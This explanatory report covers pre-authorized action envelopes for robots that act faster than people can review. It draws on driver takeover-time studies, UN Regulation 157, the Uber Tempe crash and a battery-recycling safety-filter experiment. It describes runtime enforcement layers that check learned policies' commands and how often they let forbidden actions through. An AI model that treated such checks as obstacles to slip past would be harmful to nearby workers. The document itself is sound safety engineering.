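# Pre-authorized action envelopes for robots that act faster than people can review

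## What is a pre-authorized action envelope?

A pre-authorized action envelope is the set of actions a robot may take without further approval, along with the conditions for that permission and the response required when those conditions fail. People define the envelope before the robot starts work. While the robot runs, an independent mechanism checks each proposed command and intervenes if the command would take the robot outside the envelope. This arrangement suits machines that sense and move many times a second, because a person trying to approve each movement would almost always be too late.

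A robot arm might sort metal brackets beside a factory walkway. Its owner might let it move anywhere inside a marked cell, at up to half a meter per second, as long as a scanner detects nobody in the cell. Someone has already approved the cell, the speed, the scanner and what the arm must do when a person walks in, so the arm can reach for each bracket without separate approval.

### The control loop and the learned policy

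A robot works in a repeating control loop. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, describes the steps: sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller turns the action into motor commands, and new measurements show what the movement did. The world keeps changing while the computer works, so a target that was right when the camera took its picture can be out of date by the time the arm gets there.

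An engineer programs how a conventional industrial robot chooses its actions. A growing number of robots instead use a learned policy, a controller that maps observations to actions and is trained on data or by trial and error. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. No engineer wrote the rule a learned policy follows, so nobody can read that rule to predict what the robot will do in an untested scene.

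A robot runs several control loops at different speeds. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, put the typical learned policy at 5 to 50 hertz (cycles per second). The policy usually outputs a target position, and a servo at each joint drives the joint toward it at up to 1,000 hertz. For example, the policy for the small industrial arm in *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) predicts actions at 25 hertz, and software fills in the steps between them so that the arm receives commands at 125 hertz. Helix, a humanoid control system described in *Leap-VLA* (2026), runs a seven-billion-parameter model at 7 to 9 hertz in a layer above a much smaller policy that runs at 200 hertz.

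Large networks are slow by these standards. One pass through a vision-language-action model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the joint servos need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. Designers bridge the gap with action chunking, in which the policy predicts half a second to two seconds of movement from a single observation, and the robot carries out one chunk while the network computes the next. Zhang and Deng point out that the policy does not respond to new observations during the part of the chunk the robot carries out. If somebody puts a hand in the way, only the servo reacts, and it cannot distinguish an obstacle from an intended contact. It pushes harder as the position error grows, until something yields or a limit trips. So even when the learned policy is in charge, it may not be responding to what happened in the last half second.

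### Three places for human judgment

People can approve each action before the robot carries it out, watch the robot and interrupt it, or approve bounds in advance and let the robot act inside them. The European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* uses the terms human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command for arrangements of this sort.

Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about software security, that most disputes over "human oversight" are about whether a person should approve each action or define an envelope beforehand and supervise. His level for bounded autonomy combines the envelope with a live veto. For robots it is better to keep the two separate, because only the veto depends on a person reacting in time.

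The race has a simple form. Human review of single actions can prevent harm only if

detection time + decision time + input time + machine response time < time to harm

Detection is the time the person needs to notice that something is wrong, decision is the time to choose what to do, and input is the time to press the button or take the controls. Machine response is easy to forget, but a loaded arm keeps moving after the stop signal arrives. The time on the right-hand side is measured from when the hazard first becomes noticeable.

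A person can approve each action only if the robot can safely wait for an answer. An arm holding still above an empty table can wait, but a humanoid in mid-stride or a gripper with a glass slipping from it cannot. Ghanem expresses this criterion as the ratio of the decision window to the time a competent person needs for review. When the window is shorter than the review time, the remaining options are to set bounds in advance or not to automate the action at all.

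In studies where drivers take over from an automated car, a person typically needs 2.7 seconds to get from the first sign of trouble to a deliberate input. In that time, a controller running at 50 hertz issues 135 commands, and a joint servo running at 1,000 hertz makes 2,700 corrections.

The policy makes far fewer than 135 decisions while the person is reacting, because it issues commands in chunks. If each chunk lasts half a second to two seconds, the policy observes the world only about one to five times in that period. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of how well vision-language-action models cope with changes in hardware settings, treats the command rate and the observation rate separately. It also logs a chunk of eight actions at 20 hertz in which the end of the arm traveled 4.8 centimeters in 0.4 seconds. At that pace, the arm would cover about 32 centimeters in 2.7 seconds, which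 is enough to reach somebody's hand. This estimate is based on one chunk from one task, not an average.

The same benchmark suggests that a policy would perform worse if it committed to stretches of movement long enough for a person to review. One policy, π0.5, scored 0.929 at 100 hertz under the normal procedure and 0.490 when the testers made it carry out every chunk in full before taking a new observation. A full chunk there lasted a tenth of a second, and a reviewer would need chunks many times as long.

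Slowing the robot down is more promising because it directly lengthens the time before harm occurs, and some robots are already slow. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on language models that operate robots, lists high latency between commands as a current limitation. A person could read such commands one by one. But a single planner command, such as "pick up the cup", becomes hundreds of joint commands, so a person may be able to approve the task but not each movement. Gao and colleagues observe that the useful response time depends on the physical process, and that slow task planning can coexist with rapid correction of contact. Human oversight can likewise vary within one robot, with a person approving the task, an envelope governing the movement, and a stop button covering hazards that build up slowly enough for someone to notice.

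The most direct argument for making judgments in advance concerns weapons. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) asks whether people can "stand outside of real time" and authorize actions for a future in which they will be too slow to take part. She argues that training can speed up quick, habitual reactions to a point but cannot speed up reflective reasoning, so that reasoning has to happen earlier. She proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems, modeled on the advance care directives that patients write for when they can no longer decide. Before signing it, people would have to work with the system at length in trials and in simulation, with fast operations slowed down so that they can go through each decision.

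The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose position Devitt reports, wants effective human supervision of autonomous weapons and timely intervention and deactivation. A directive signed beforehand provides none of these by itself. The medical analogy is also loose, because doctors bound by a patient's directive can use judgment at the bedside to interpret it, while a robot has only sensors and code to interpret its envelope. There is a separate dispute about how far a person who signed in advance remains answerable for the outcome.

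### The parts of an envelope

Ghanem uses the term "pre-authorised action envelope" for a class of actions that a machine may take at speed, within bounds set by an accountable person. A robot's envelope needs five parts, shown here for the imaginary sorting arm.

| Part | What people fix in advance | The sorting arm |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Which movements, speeds, forces and tools the robot may use | Any motion inside the cell, up to 0.5 meters per second |
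| Conditions of validity | What must be true for the permission to hold | The scanner works and reports nobody in the cell |
| Duration | When the permission lapses | End of the shift |
| Response at the limit | What the robot does when a command or a condition fails | Brake to a standstill and hold the bracket |
| Approver | Who accepted the bounds and answers for them | The named manager of the line |

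Duration is the easiest part of an envelope to leave out. Ghanem's examples from network defense include blocking a source of traffic with automatic expiry, so that the permission ends unless someone renews it. For a robot, an expiry date also guards against slow change, such as worn brakes or a new walkway.

Ghanem's account needs more adjustment on reversibility. In software, he writes, the defining property of an action inside the envelope is that the organization can undo it in tolerable time, as when an administrator lifts a wrongly placed block. Much less of what a robot does can be undone. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) lists a dropped object, a collision and excessive force as irreversible outcomes. Ghanem's assignment rule also allows bounded autonomy for an action that is hard to reverse, provided that a check independent of the acting model exists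 for the property that matters. He ranks deterministic and formally proven checks highest. Most robot envelopes have to qualify this way, so their soundness depends on the quality of the check.

Robots also need a different response from software agents at the limit of the envelope. A software agent can queue a request for an action outside its envelope, or skip the action if it cannot wait. Refusing a robot's command does not determine what the robot does next, because a moving arm has momentum and a walking robot has to put its foot somewhere. Its envelope therefore needs more than a list of permitted actions. It also needs a fallback, a separately checked behavior that takes over when no proposed action can be allowed.

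*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), which deals with AI agents in general, formally defines a similar idea called a "delegation envelope". This is the set of available actions that pass four tests at a given moment: semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional. The agent acts inside the set, must ask at its boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. Asking at the boundary doesn't work for fast robots, for the reason already given, but a second definition in the paper suits them well. When the tests rely on uncertain evidence, the confidence required to act rises with the severity of the action. A robot's conditions nearly always rely on uncertain evidence. "Nobody is in the cell" means only that the scanner detects nobody, and a scanner can be dirty or badly aimed. An owner might accept modest confidence that the bin contains brackets but require far more that the walkway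 is clear.

### The envelope, the policy and the enforcement mechanism

A pre-authorized action envelope is separate from the learned policy that works within it and the mechanism that enforces it, though people often confuse the three. The policy proposes actions. The envelope is a specification of limits, which could exist on paper without a robot. The enforcement mechanism is hardware or software that compares the proposed actions with the specification. In the common design, it includes a safety filter that passes, alters or rejects each command. An error in any one of the three can cause harm even if the other two are correct. For example, a policy can make a robot drop brackets repeatedly without leaving the envelope, and a filter that works perfectly will still enforce a speed limit that someone set too high.

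Qin and colleagues build their design on this separation. In their framework, an agent plans and requests actions, packaged skills carry them out, and a distinct layer checks requests against explicit rules, watches execution and can interrupt it. They argue that engineers can then test the checking layer on its own and adapt the rules to a new site without retraining the agent. In 1,000 randomized simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorized actions. When conditions drifted during execution, the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely fell from 100% to 22.2%. These are large improvements, but the layer still let through nearly 4% of the actions its rules forbade.

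The idea has precedents in older safety systems. An interlock cuts the power when someone opens a machine's guard door, and flight-envelope protection in many fly-by-wire airliners keeps the aircraft within attitude and speed limits whatever the pilot commands. The Simplex architecture, which Qin and colleagues name as a forerunner, is closer to learned robots. It lets a simple, highly assured controller override a more capable but less verified one.

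### Learned and general-purpose controllers

These older devices mostly guarded machines whose normal behavior an engineer had designed, which is less and less the case. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a new vision-language-action model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as the company's most capable. The Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate. One model tracked the overall workflow and another controlled the arms and hands. The trial was a proof of concept, and the company did not disclose how many attempts it covered or how long it ran. The success rate also doesn't show what happened in the other 4% of attempts, which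 matters more for an envelope because an arm in the walkway is a more serious failure than a bracket on the floor.

General-purpose language models, which were not built specifically for robots, can now do some of this work as well. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave such models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice episodes per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes in each of ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Performance varied widely by task. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. But across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Watching a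 model walk the robot would have given an approver little basis for predicting how well it could load dishes.

The controllers also change quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in November 2026, nine of the ten highest-ranked policies in the evaluation company Playground's index were less than three months old. Language models held the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot controller. At that rate, an approval tied to one policy's observed behavior would soon be out of date. This is a practical reason to write the envelope in terms of the robot's movements and surroundings, so that the wording can stay the same when the model is replaced.

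## How quickly can a person take over from a machine?

Most of the evidence on how fast people can take over from machines comes from cars. A driver whose car has been steering itself may have to resume control at a few seconds' notice, and researchers have measured how long this takes in well over a hundred experiments. The results indicate how much an approver can expect of a person who is supposed to step in when a robot reaches its limit.

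### Takeover time and time budget

Takeover time is the time from a request to take control, or another stated cue, to the person's first deliberate control input. The time budget is how long the person has before the system reaches its limit. Suppose a car sounds a chime 7 seconds before it would hit an obstacle, and the driver brakes 3 seconds after the chime. The time budget is 7 seconds, the takeover time is 3 seconds, and the driver has 4 seconds left to slow down or change lanes.

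Researchers disagree about when to stop timing a takeover. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found two conventions. Some experimenters stop when the driver is physically ready, for instance with both hands back on the wheel. Others wait for the first conscious input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down.

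Liang and colleagues use the second convention because a driver can have their hands on the wheel without yet being in control. The time drivers need to get their hands back on the wheel varies little between situations, probably because the movement is largely a reflex, but the time they need to work out what is happening and what to do varies more. A driver who looks up from a film can grip the wheel before knowing which lane is blocked. The 2-degree threshold is still an indirect measure of a conscious decision, since a startled jerk of the wheel would also pass it.

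### What the averages describe

The typical figure of 2.7 seconds comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Its 520 takeover times had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each of these times is the average for a group of people in one experimental condition, so the slowest drivers in a group took longer than its average.

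The top of the range comes from a single unusual experiment, in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown and had little reason to hurry. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Du and colleagues, 2021) trained a prediction model on the same data but excluded that value because no other exceeded 8.7 seconds. The averages make people look faster than they are, because drivers who never responded have no takeover time and are left out. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide what time budget is safe, since collisions depend on the slowest responses rather than the mean.

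The meta-analysis is more useful for identifying what speeds people up or slows them down. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to requests that included sound than to those that were only visual, although few studies made that comparison. They also responded one second faster the second time they had to take over. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, so their averages reflect considerable practice that a driver facing a first real emergency would lack.

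Most of the experimental conditions were also fairly urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied the more ordinary case, where a car hands back control with no hazard ahead, as it might before a highway exit. They put 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles per hour and asked them either to monitor the system or to read a newspaper. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. At that speed, a car travels about 800 meters in the longest of those times. Drivers reading a newspaper were slower and varied more than those who only monitored.

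A driver who takes over slowly when nothing is urgent may have been able to act sooner. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to intervene quickly from the motivation to do so. This distinction may explain why they found no consistent effect of age, even though older people are slower in simple reaction tests.

### The time budget changes the takeover time

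If people take over more slowly when they have more time, a designer can't look up a fixed takeover time and add it to a schedule. The review by Liang and colleagues includes six experiments that tested more than one time budget and reported a mean takeover time for each.

| Driving speed | Time budgets tested | Mean takeover times |
|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5 and 7 s | 2.10 and 2.89 s |
| 110 km/h | 4 and 8 s | 2.28 and 2.80 s |
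| 97 km/h | 4 and 7 s | 1.75 and 1.79 s |
| 72 km/h | 4.5 and 7.5 s | 2.07 and 1.91 s |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s |
| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s |

Drivers usually took over more slowly when they had a longer time budget, but they used only a small part of the extra time before taking control. In the last experiment, raising the budget from 3 to 15 seconds added about one second to the mean takeover time, which left drivers an average of about 11 more seconds to look around and maneuver after taking control.

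The mean still hides the people who miss the deadline. One group in the review consisted of young drivers who were on the phone in medium traffic when they heard a request to take over. Their mean takeover time was 3.70 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.97 seconds. If their times followed a normal distribution, the share who would miss a 5-second budget is

P(T > 5) = 1 − Φ((5 − 3.70) / 0.97) = 1 − Φ(1.34) ≈ 0.09

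where T is the takeover time and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Roughly one driver in ten would be too late, although the average driver would have 1.3 seconds to spare.

Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically right-skewed, with a long tail of slow responses, rather than normally distributed. A log-normal distribution has such a tail, and with the same mean and standard deviation it gives a share of 9.7%, almost the same as the normal distribution does. The choice of distribution matters much more for a longer time budget. At 7 seconds, the normal distribution predicts that about 1 driver in 3,000 would be late, while the log-normal predicts about 1 in 200. In a fleet whose cars make 1,000 requests a day, that means one late driver every three days under the normal distribution and nearly five a day under the log-normal. An experiment with a few dozen participants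 is too small to show which prediction is right.

Another problem with the 5-second estimate is that the drivers in this group had 7 seconds. With only 5, they would probably have hurried. Fewer than one in ten might then have missed the deadline, but some would have met it by braking or swerving before they understood the situation. Several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found such fast but hazardous responses when drivers had little time.

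### Can a person have too much time?

Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. When the budget is shorter than the takeover time, the driver is late or overreacts. Outcomes improve with a longer budget because the driver has time to understand the scene. Beyond some point, outcomes worsen again because drivers come to regard an early request as a false alarm or find the long handover tiresome.

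The curve is a qualitative proposal, and nobody has yet measured its shape. Many experiments show harm from short budgets, but the evidence against long ones is weaker. Liang and colleagues expect safety to level off and remain high as budgets lengthen, and much of the decline they describe is in comfort and efficiency. One study in the review found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The safety risk from long budgets is that a driver who sees no hazard might ignore the request, and how often that happens depends on the warning as well as the budget's length.

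A simulator experiment by the same team gives a rough idea of where the improvement stops. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), 57 drivers each took over nine times at 100 kilometers per hour, always with a budget of 7 seconds. Drivers did best when they had 5 to 6 seconds left after taking control, with little difference between 5 and 6. But because the budget never changed, only the drivers who reacted within a second or two had that much time left. They may have done better because they were more alert or skilled, not because of the extra seconds.

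The researchers propose an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long the driver will need in the current situation and adds a margin. The participants never drove with such a system. The researchers calculated the budgets it would have offered and compared them with the budgets the drivers said they wanted. The average error was 13% smaller than with a fixed 7-second budget. An adaptive budget is a weak basis for an action envelope because the prediction relies on cameras and sensors that watch the driver, and an error could take away time from a person who needs it. A prudent approver would set a minimum budget that no prediction can shorten.

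### From simulators to roads

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Simulators let researchers repeat dangerous events safely, but participants who know that nothing can hit them may respond more slowly. Liang and colleagues compare the meta-analysis with 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall mean was 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the experiments. The two sets of drivers differed in too many ways for the gap to show how simulators alone affect takeover time.

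*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a much larger dataset from ordinary driving, with 16,446 video clips from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before and after a driver-assistance system switched off, and includes the car's speed, the driver's inputs and the distance to the vehicle in front. About two-thirds of the clips involve systems installed by the carmaker, and the rest involve the open-source system openpilot.

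Drivers often switch assistance off for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a turn or a red light. Wang and Zhou removed those cases and kept 6,206 hand-reviewed takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and in many cars pressing the brake pedal switches the system off, so the order of events partly reflects how the car works. The result still shows that drivers usually did not wait for the car to hand over control.

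Wang and Zhou's more important result is that cars often came closer to a collision after the takeover than before it. They measured time-to-collision, the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time-to-collision in the next five seconds was below the lowest in the five seconds before. Averaged over events with braking, time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. The researchers estimate that half of the closing conflicts were over within 2.1 seconds and about a quarter lasted more than five.

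One could read the 78.5% as evidence that drivers made things worse, but the arithmetic of braking explains much of it. If the gap is s, the closing speed is c, and the driver brakes b meters per second squared harder than the vehicle ahead, then

rate of change of time-to-collision = −1 + s·b / c²

When a driver takes over while closing on the vehicle ahead, time-to-collision keeps falling until the driver brakes harder than that vehicle by more than c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. Half that difference, c²/2s, is enough to avoid a crash if the driver sustains it. For example, with a gap of 30 meters and a closing speed of 10 meters per second, time-to-collision is 3 seconds. A driver who brakes 2 meters per second squared harder than the vehicle ahead will avoid a collision with 5 meters to spare, but time-to-collision falls to 2.2 seconds before it recovers. A successful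 intervention can therefore look like a worsening situation for several seconds, and the data can't show what would have happened if driver assistance had stayed on.

The dataset is also limited because volunteers contributed many of the drives and most of the recordings come from North America. When team members relabeled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, they agreed 79.4% of the time on what kind of event each clip showed. Most of these drivers received no request to take over, so ADAS-TO can't provide a takeover time to compare with the 2.72 seconds.

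### Supervising and being recalled

The drivers in ADAS-TO were using systems at Level 2 on the standard scale of driving automation, where the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car asks for help, so takeover time means something different there.

A driver called back from another task has to put it down, look up and make sense of the traffic. In the meta-analysis, the mean takeover time was 2.80 seconds in studies at Level 3 and above and 2.14 seconds in studies at Level 2, where the driver supervises the car. A driver called back from another task gets a warning if the car detects its limit in time. A supervisor may get no warning, and then the delay depends on whether they are looking at the road when the hazard appears. Experiments that time the takeover from a warning chime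 can't measure that delay.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018 shows how slowly a person can take over from a machine. An Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

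The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, because false alarms were common and the operator was supposed to handle real hazards. The warning sounded with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the test system was driving. That left the operator as the only backup, and she had been looking down, toward her phone, until about a second before impact. She took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

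The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticized Uber's safety assessment, its oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against the inattention that automation encourages. The 5.6 seconds were about twice the average takeover time in experiments, so a person could have intervened, but only by watching continuously for an event that almost never happened. Nobody could have responded to a warning given 0.2 seconds before impact.

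### A rule for drivers who do not respond

The driver has a more limited role under *UN Regulation No. 157*, which has applied since January 2021. It covers automated lane-keeping systems on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The version in force from January 2023 allows these systems to operate at up to 130 kilometers per hour, compared with 60 originally (United Nations, 2023).

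When the car approaches a situation it cannot handle, such as the end of the highway or missing lane markings, it issues a "transition demand" asking the driver to take over. Screens that the driver was using for other activities must switch off at once. If the driver fails to resume control during the transition phase, the car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre" by itself, and it must be able to come to a stop. If a collision is imminent and braking at less than 5 meters per second squared could no longer prevent it, the regulation requires the system to perform an emergency maneuver without relying on the driver.

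This is very close to an action envelope, with a person added as a backup. The driver activates the system under stated conditions, the car acts alone within them, and it asks the driver to take over only when there is time to respond. If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a prepared maneuver. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds, according to the simulator study by Liang and colleagues. At 130 kilometers per hour, a car covers about 360 meters in that time, so it must either detect the problem far in advance or slow down while it waits. Ten seconds would still have been too short for the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, which is why the prepared maneuver is essential.

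The regulation is still changing. The United Nations treaty record lists amendment notices up to January 19, 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) records the adoption of a supplement that mainly concerns lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a further supplement that was due for a vote in June 2026. It would remove lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if authorities have already approved them under a separate UN regulation for automated driving systems. Cars with nobody at the wheel need a different fallback, sometimes with help from a remote operator.

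### What carries over to robots

Far fewer experiments have timed workers reacting to an industrial robot that moves unexpectedly, so an approver has to decide which parts of the driving evidence apply. The general pattern probably applies. There is no reason to think that very slow responses disappear from the long tail on a factory floor, or that a worker carrying a heavy part can reach a stop button as quickly as one with free hands. Sound should also keep its advantage over a visual signal if the worker can hear it, which isn't certain beside a noisy press.

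The numbers transfer less well. A driver has to choose between braking and steering while watching other traffic, and often has to continue driving afterwards. A worker beside a robot arm may only need to press a button or step back, which is simpler and should take less time. The closest match in the meta-analysis is an experiment in which people took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake after seeing a conspicuous red stop sign. But they had been told what to look for and had a foot pedal ready, unlike a worker who has seen the same arm pick up brackets all month.

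Robots also tend to leave less time before harm occurs. Highway drivers usually have tens of meters between them and the vehicle ahead, while a worker's hand may be 20 centimeters from a gripper. At the sorting arm's limit of half a meter per second, the gripper crosses that distance in 0.4 seconds, less than half the time people needed to brake for the stop sign. It would travel 43 centimeters in 0.87 seconds and 1.36 meters in 2.72 seconds, not counting the distance the arm needs to stop. With a hand 20 centimeters away, even an alert person with a thumb on the button would be too late. A scanner has to detect the worker before the hand comes near, so factory rules account for both how fast a person can approach a machine and how fast the machine can stop.

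A robot's motion is also harder to interpret. Drivers know what a car in the next lane is likely to do, because it follows the road and can't move directly sideways. An arm with six or seven joints can reach the same point in many ways, and a learned policy may choose one that nobody in the room has seen before. The worker then spends part of their reaction time deciding whether the movement is wrong. In the driving experiments, a chime usually alerted drivers to the problem. A robot can give such a warning only when it detects a problem, and a policy that has misread the scene may continue without one.

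People are still useful for problems that can wait. If the sorting arm runs out of brackets or can't identify a part, it can hold still and signal for help, and an answer after 25 seconds is nearly as good as one after 2.

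## How is an envelope written down?

When a hazard can't wait for a person to review it, the robot needs a rule that a computer can check before each movement. No sensor measures hurt, so whoever writes the envelope has to replace "Don't hurt anybody" with limits on quantities the robot can measure, such as distance and speed.

### From a hazard to a rule

The procedure has six steps. For the sorting arm beside the walkway, they might go like this:

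1. Name the harm. The arm strikes somebody walking past the cell.
2. Find the physical conditions that produce it. Part of the arm, or the bracket it is holding, crosses the edge of the cell while moving.
3. Choose variables the robot can measure. Sensors in the joints give the gripper's position and speed, and the owner knows the size of the brackets.
4. Set a limit. Neither the arm nor the bracket may cross the edge.
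5. Add a margin for error and delay. The arm must start braking some distance before the edge.
6. State the response. The arm brakes to a standstill and keeps hold of the bracket.

The margin takes some arithmetic. If the arm moves toward the edge at speed v, starts braking after a delay t, slows down at a rate a, and measures its position with an error of up to e, then

margin = v·t + v²/2a + e

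At 0.5 meters per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds, braking of 2 meters per second squared and an error of 2 centimeters, the margin is about 13 centimeters. At half that speed it is 6 centimeters, so the rule can let the arm work closer to the edge when it moves slowly. The rule needs to check speed as well as position because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a robot can be inside its position limit but already moving too fast to stop before crossing it.

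Finding the physical conditions is harder than the arithmetic, because one harm can have several causes. A robot may crush a cup by gripping it too hard, or by reaching for the place where the cup used to be. A force limit prevents the first, but preventing the second requires checking how old the position estimate is. Gao and colleagues recommend a record for each hazard that lists who or what it could harm, what triggers it, which signals reveal it and how severe it is.

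System-Theoretic Process Analysis is a method for finding unsafe commands. For each command, an analyst asks what happens if the controller omits it, issues it in the wrong situation, issues it too early or too late, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. For the sorting arm, the analyst might find a restart command that comes before a visitor has fully left the cell. The method can't guarantee that the analyst has considered every case.

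### Motion, context, accumulation and duration

Limits differ in what the robot has to know in order to check them. An imaginary kitchen robot would need at least four kinds.

| Kind of limit | Example | What the robot has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | The hand moves at most 0.3 meters per second near the sink | Its own position and speed |
| Context | Knives stay in the drawer while a child is in the room | Who is present and which object is which |
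| Accumulation | At most three attempts to open a stuck jar | What it has already done |
| Duration | A pan stays on a lit burner for at most ten minutes | When the burner came on |

Motion limits are the easiest to check because the robot's own sensors measure the relevant quantities. Context limits depend on recognition, which can fail. Accumulation limits need a record that survives a restart, because otherwise restarting the robot resets the count and allows three more attempts at the jar.

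An accumulation limit can also mislead if it applies to an average. Researchers who train robots by trial and error often limit the average total of unsafe events per run. An average limit of one hard contact per run would allow 99 runs with no hard contacts and one run with 100. Gao and colleagues note that an average limit guarantees nothing about a single run, so an envelope needs a limit that applies to every run.

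### A rule for two battery terminals

Batteries that arrive for recycling may still hold a charge. If a robot carries a piece of metal across both terminals of a cell, the metal can short-circuit it. Metal near only one terminal does not create that fault. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested in simulation how to write this hazard as a rule. The robot ran OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that the researchers kept frozen, so any improvement in safety came from the filter.

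The filter predicted where the load would be over the next three control steps and checked its distance from each terminal. If d₁ and d₂ are those distances and m is the margin, the two basic rules are

both-terminals rule: reject if d₁ ≤ m and d₂ ≤ m

either-terminal rule: reject if d₁ ≤ m or d₂ ≤ m

The both-terminals rule matches the physical hazard, while the either-terminal rule forbids more than it needs to. A third rule combined them, with a wide margin for approaching both terminals and a narrower one for approaching either. In the main test, the terminals were 50 millimeters apart, at the height where the robot carried its load. An episode counted as hazardous if the load came within 20 millimeters of both terminals. Without a filter, 26.9% of episodes were hazardous, and the robot completed its task in 44.8%.

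With a margin of 5 millimeters, the either-terminal rule looked much safer, with hazards in 8.0% of episodes compared with 31.2% for the both-terminals rule. The both-terminals rule was no better than having no filter, because it intervened only after the load was well within the 20-millimeter hazard distance. But when the both-terminals margin was widened to 20 millimeters and the either-terminal margin to 10, both rules had hazards in 1.6% of episodes. Task completion was also similar, at 42.7% and 44.3%. A load on its way to both terminals gets close to one of them first, so both rules catch it if their margins are wide enough. The combined rule did about as well.

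The response to a rejected command mattered much more than the shape of the rule. These results are for the both-terminals rule at 20 millimeters, with 192 episodes per comparison.

| Response to a rejected command | Tasks completed | Episodes with a hazard | Commands rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Back away from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
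| Make the smallest acceptable correction | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Try a list of alternatives, closest to the original first | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

The robot completed about a third as many tasks when it held still as when it backed away, and it was no safer. This is probably because the frozen policy kept issuing the same blocked movement while the arm sat beside the limit, which would also explain why the filter rejected a fifth of all commands. The two gentler responses stayed close to the policy's commands, which kept the load near the terminals, and many more episodes had a hazard. The choice of response mattered most in this experiment, and an envelope omits it if it lists forbidden positions but leaves the response to a programmer's default.

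The choice of variable also affected safety. Many robots can detect contact, but in one set of tests two-thirds of the hazards involved no contact. A filter that reacted to contact intervened on 9.7% of actions without lowering the hazard rate.

In the main results, the filter used the exact size and position of everything, which a real robot would not have. With a typical error of 20 millimeters in the terminal positions, hazards under the either-terminal rule rose from 1.6% to 9.4%. A typical error of only 10 millimeters in the load's size raised them to 12.0%. Errors in the two terminal positions can go in different directions, but underestimating the load's size makes every distance look safer than it is.

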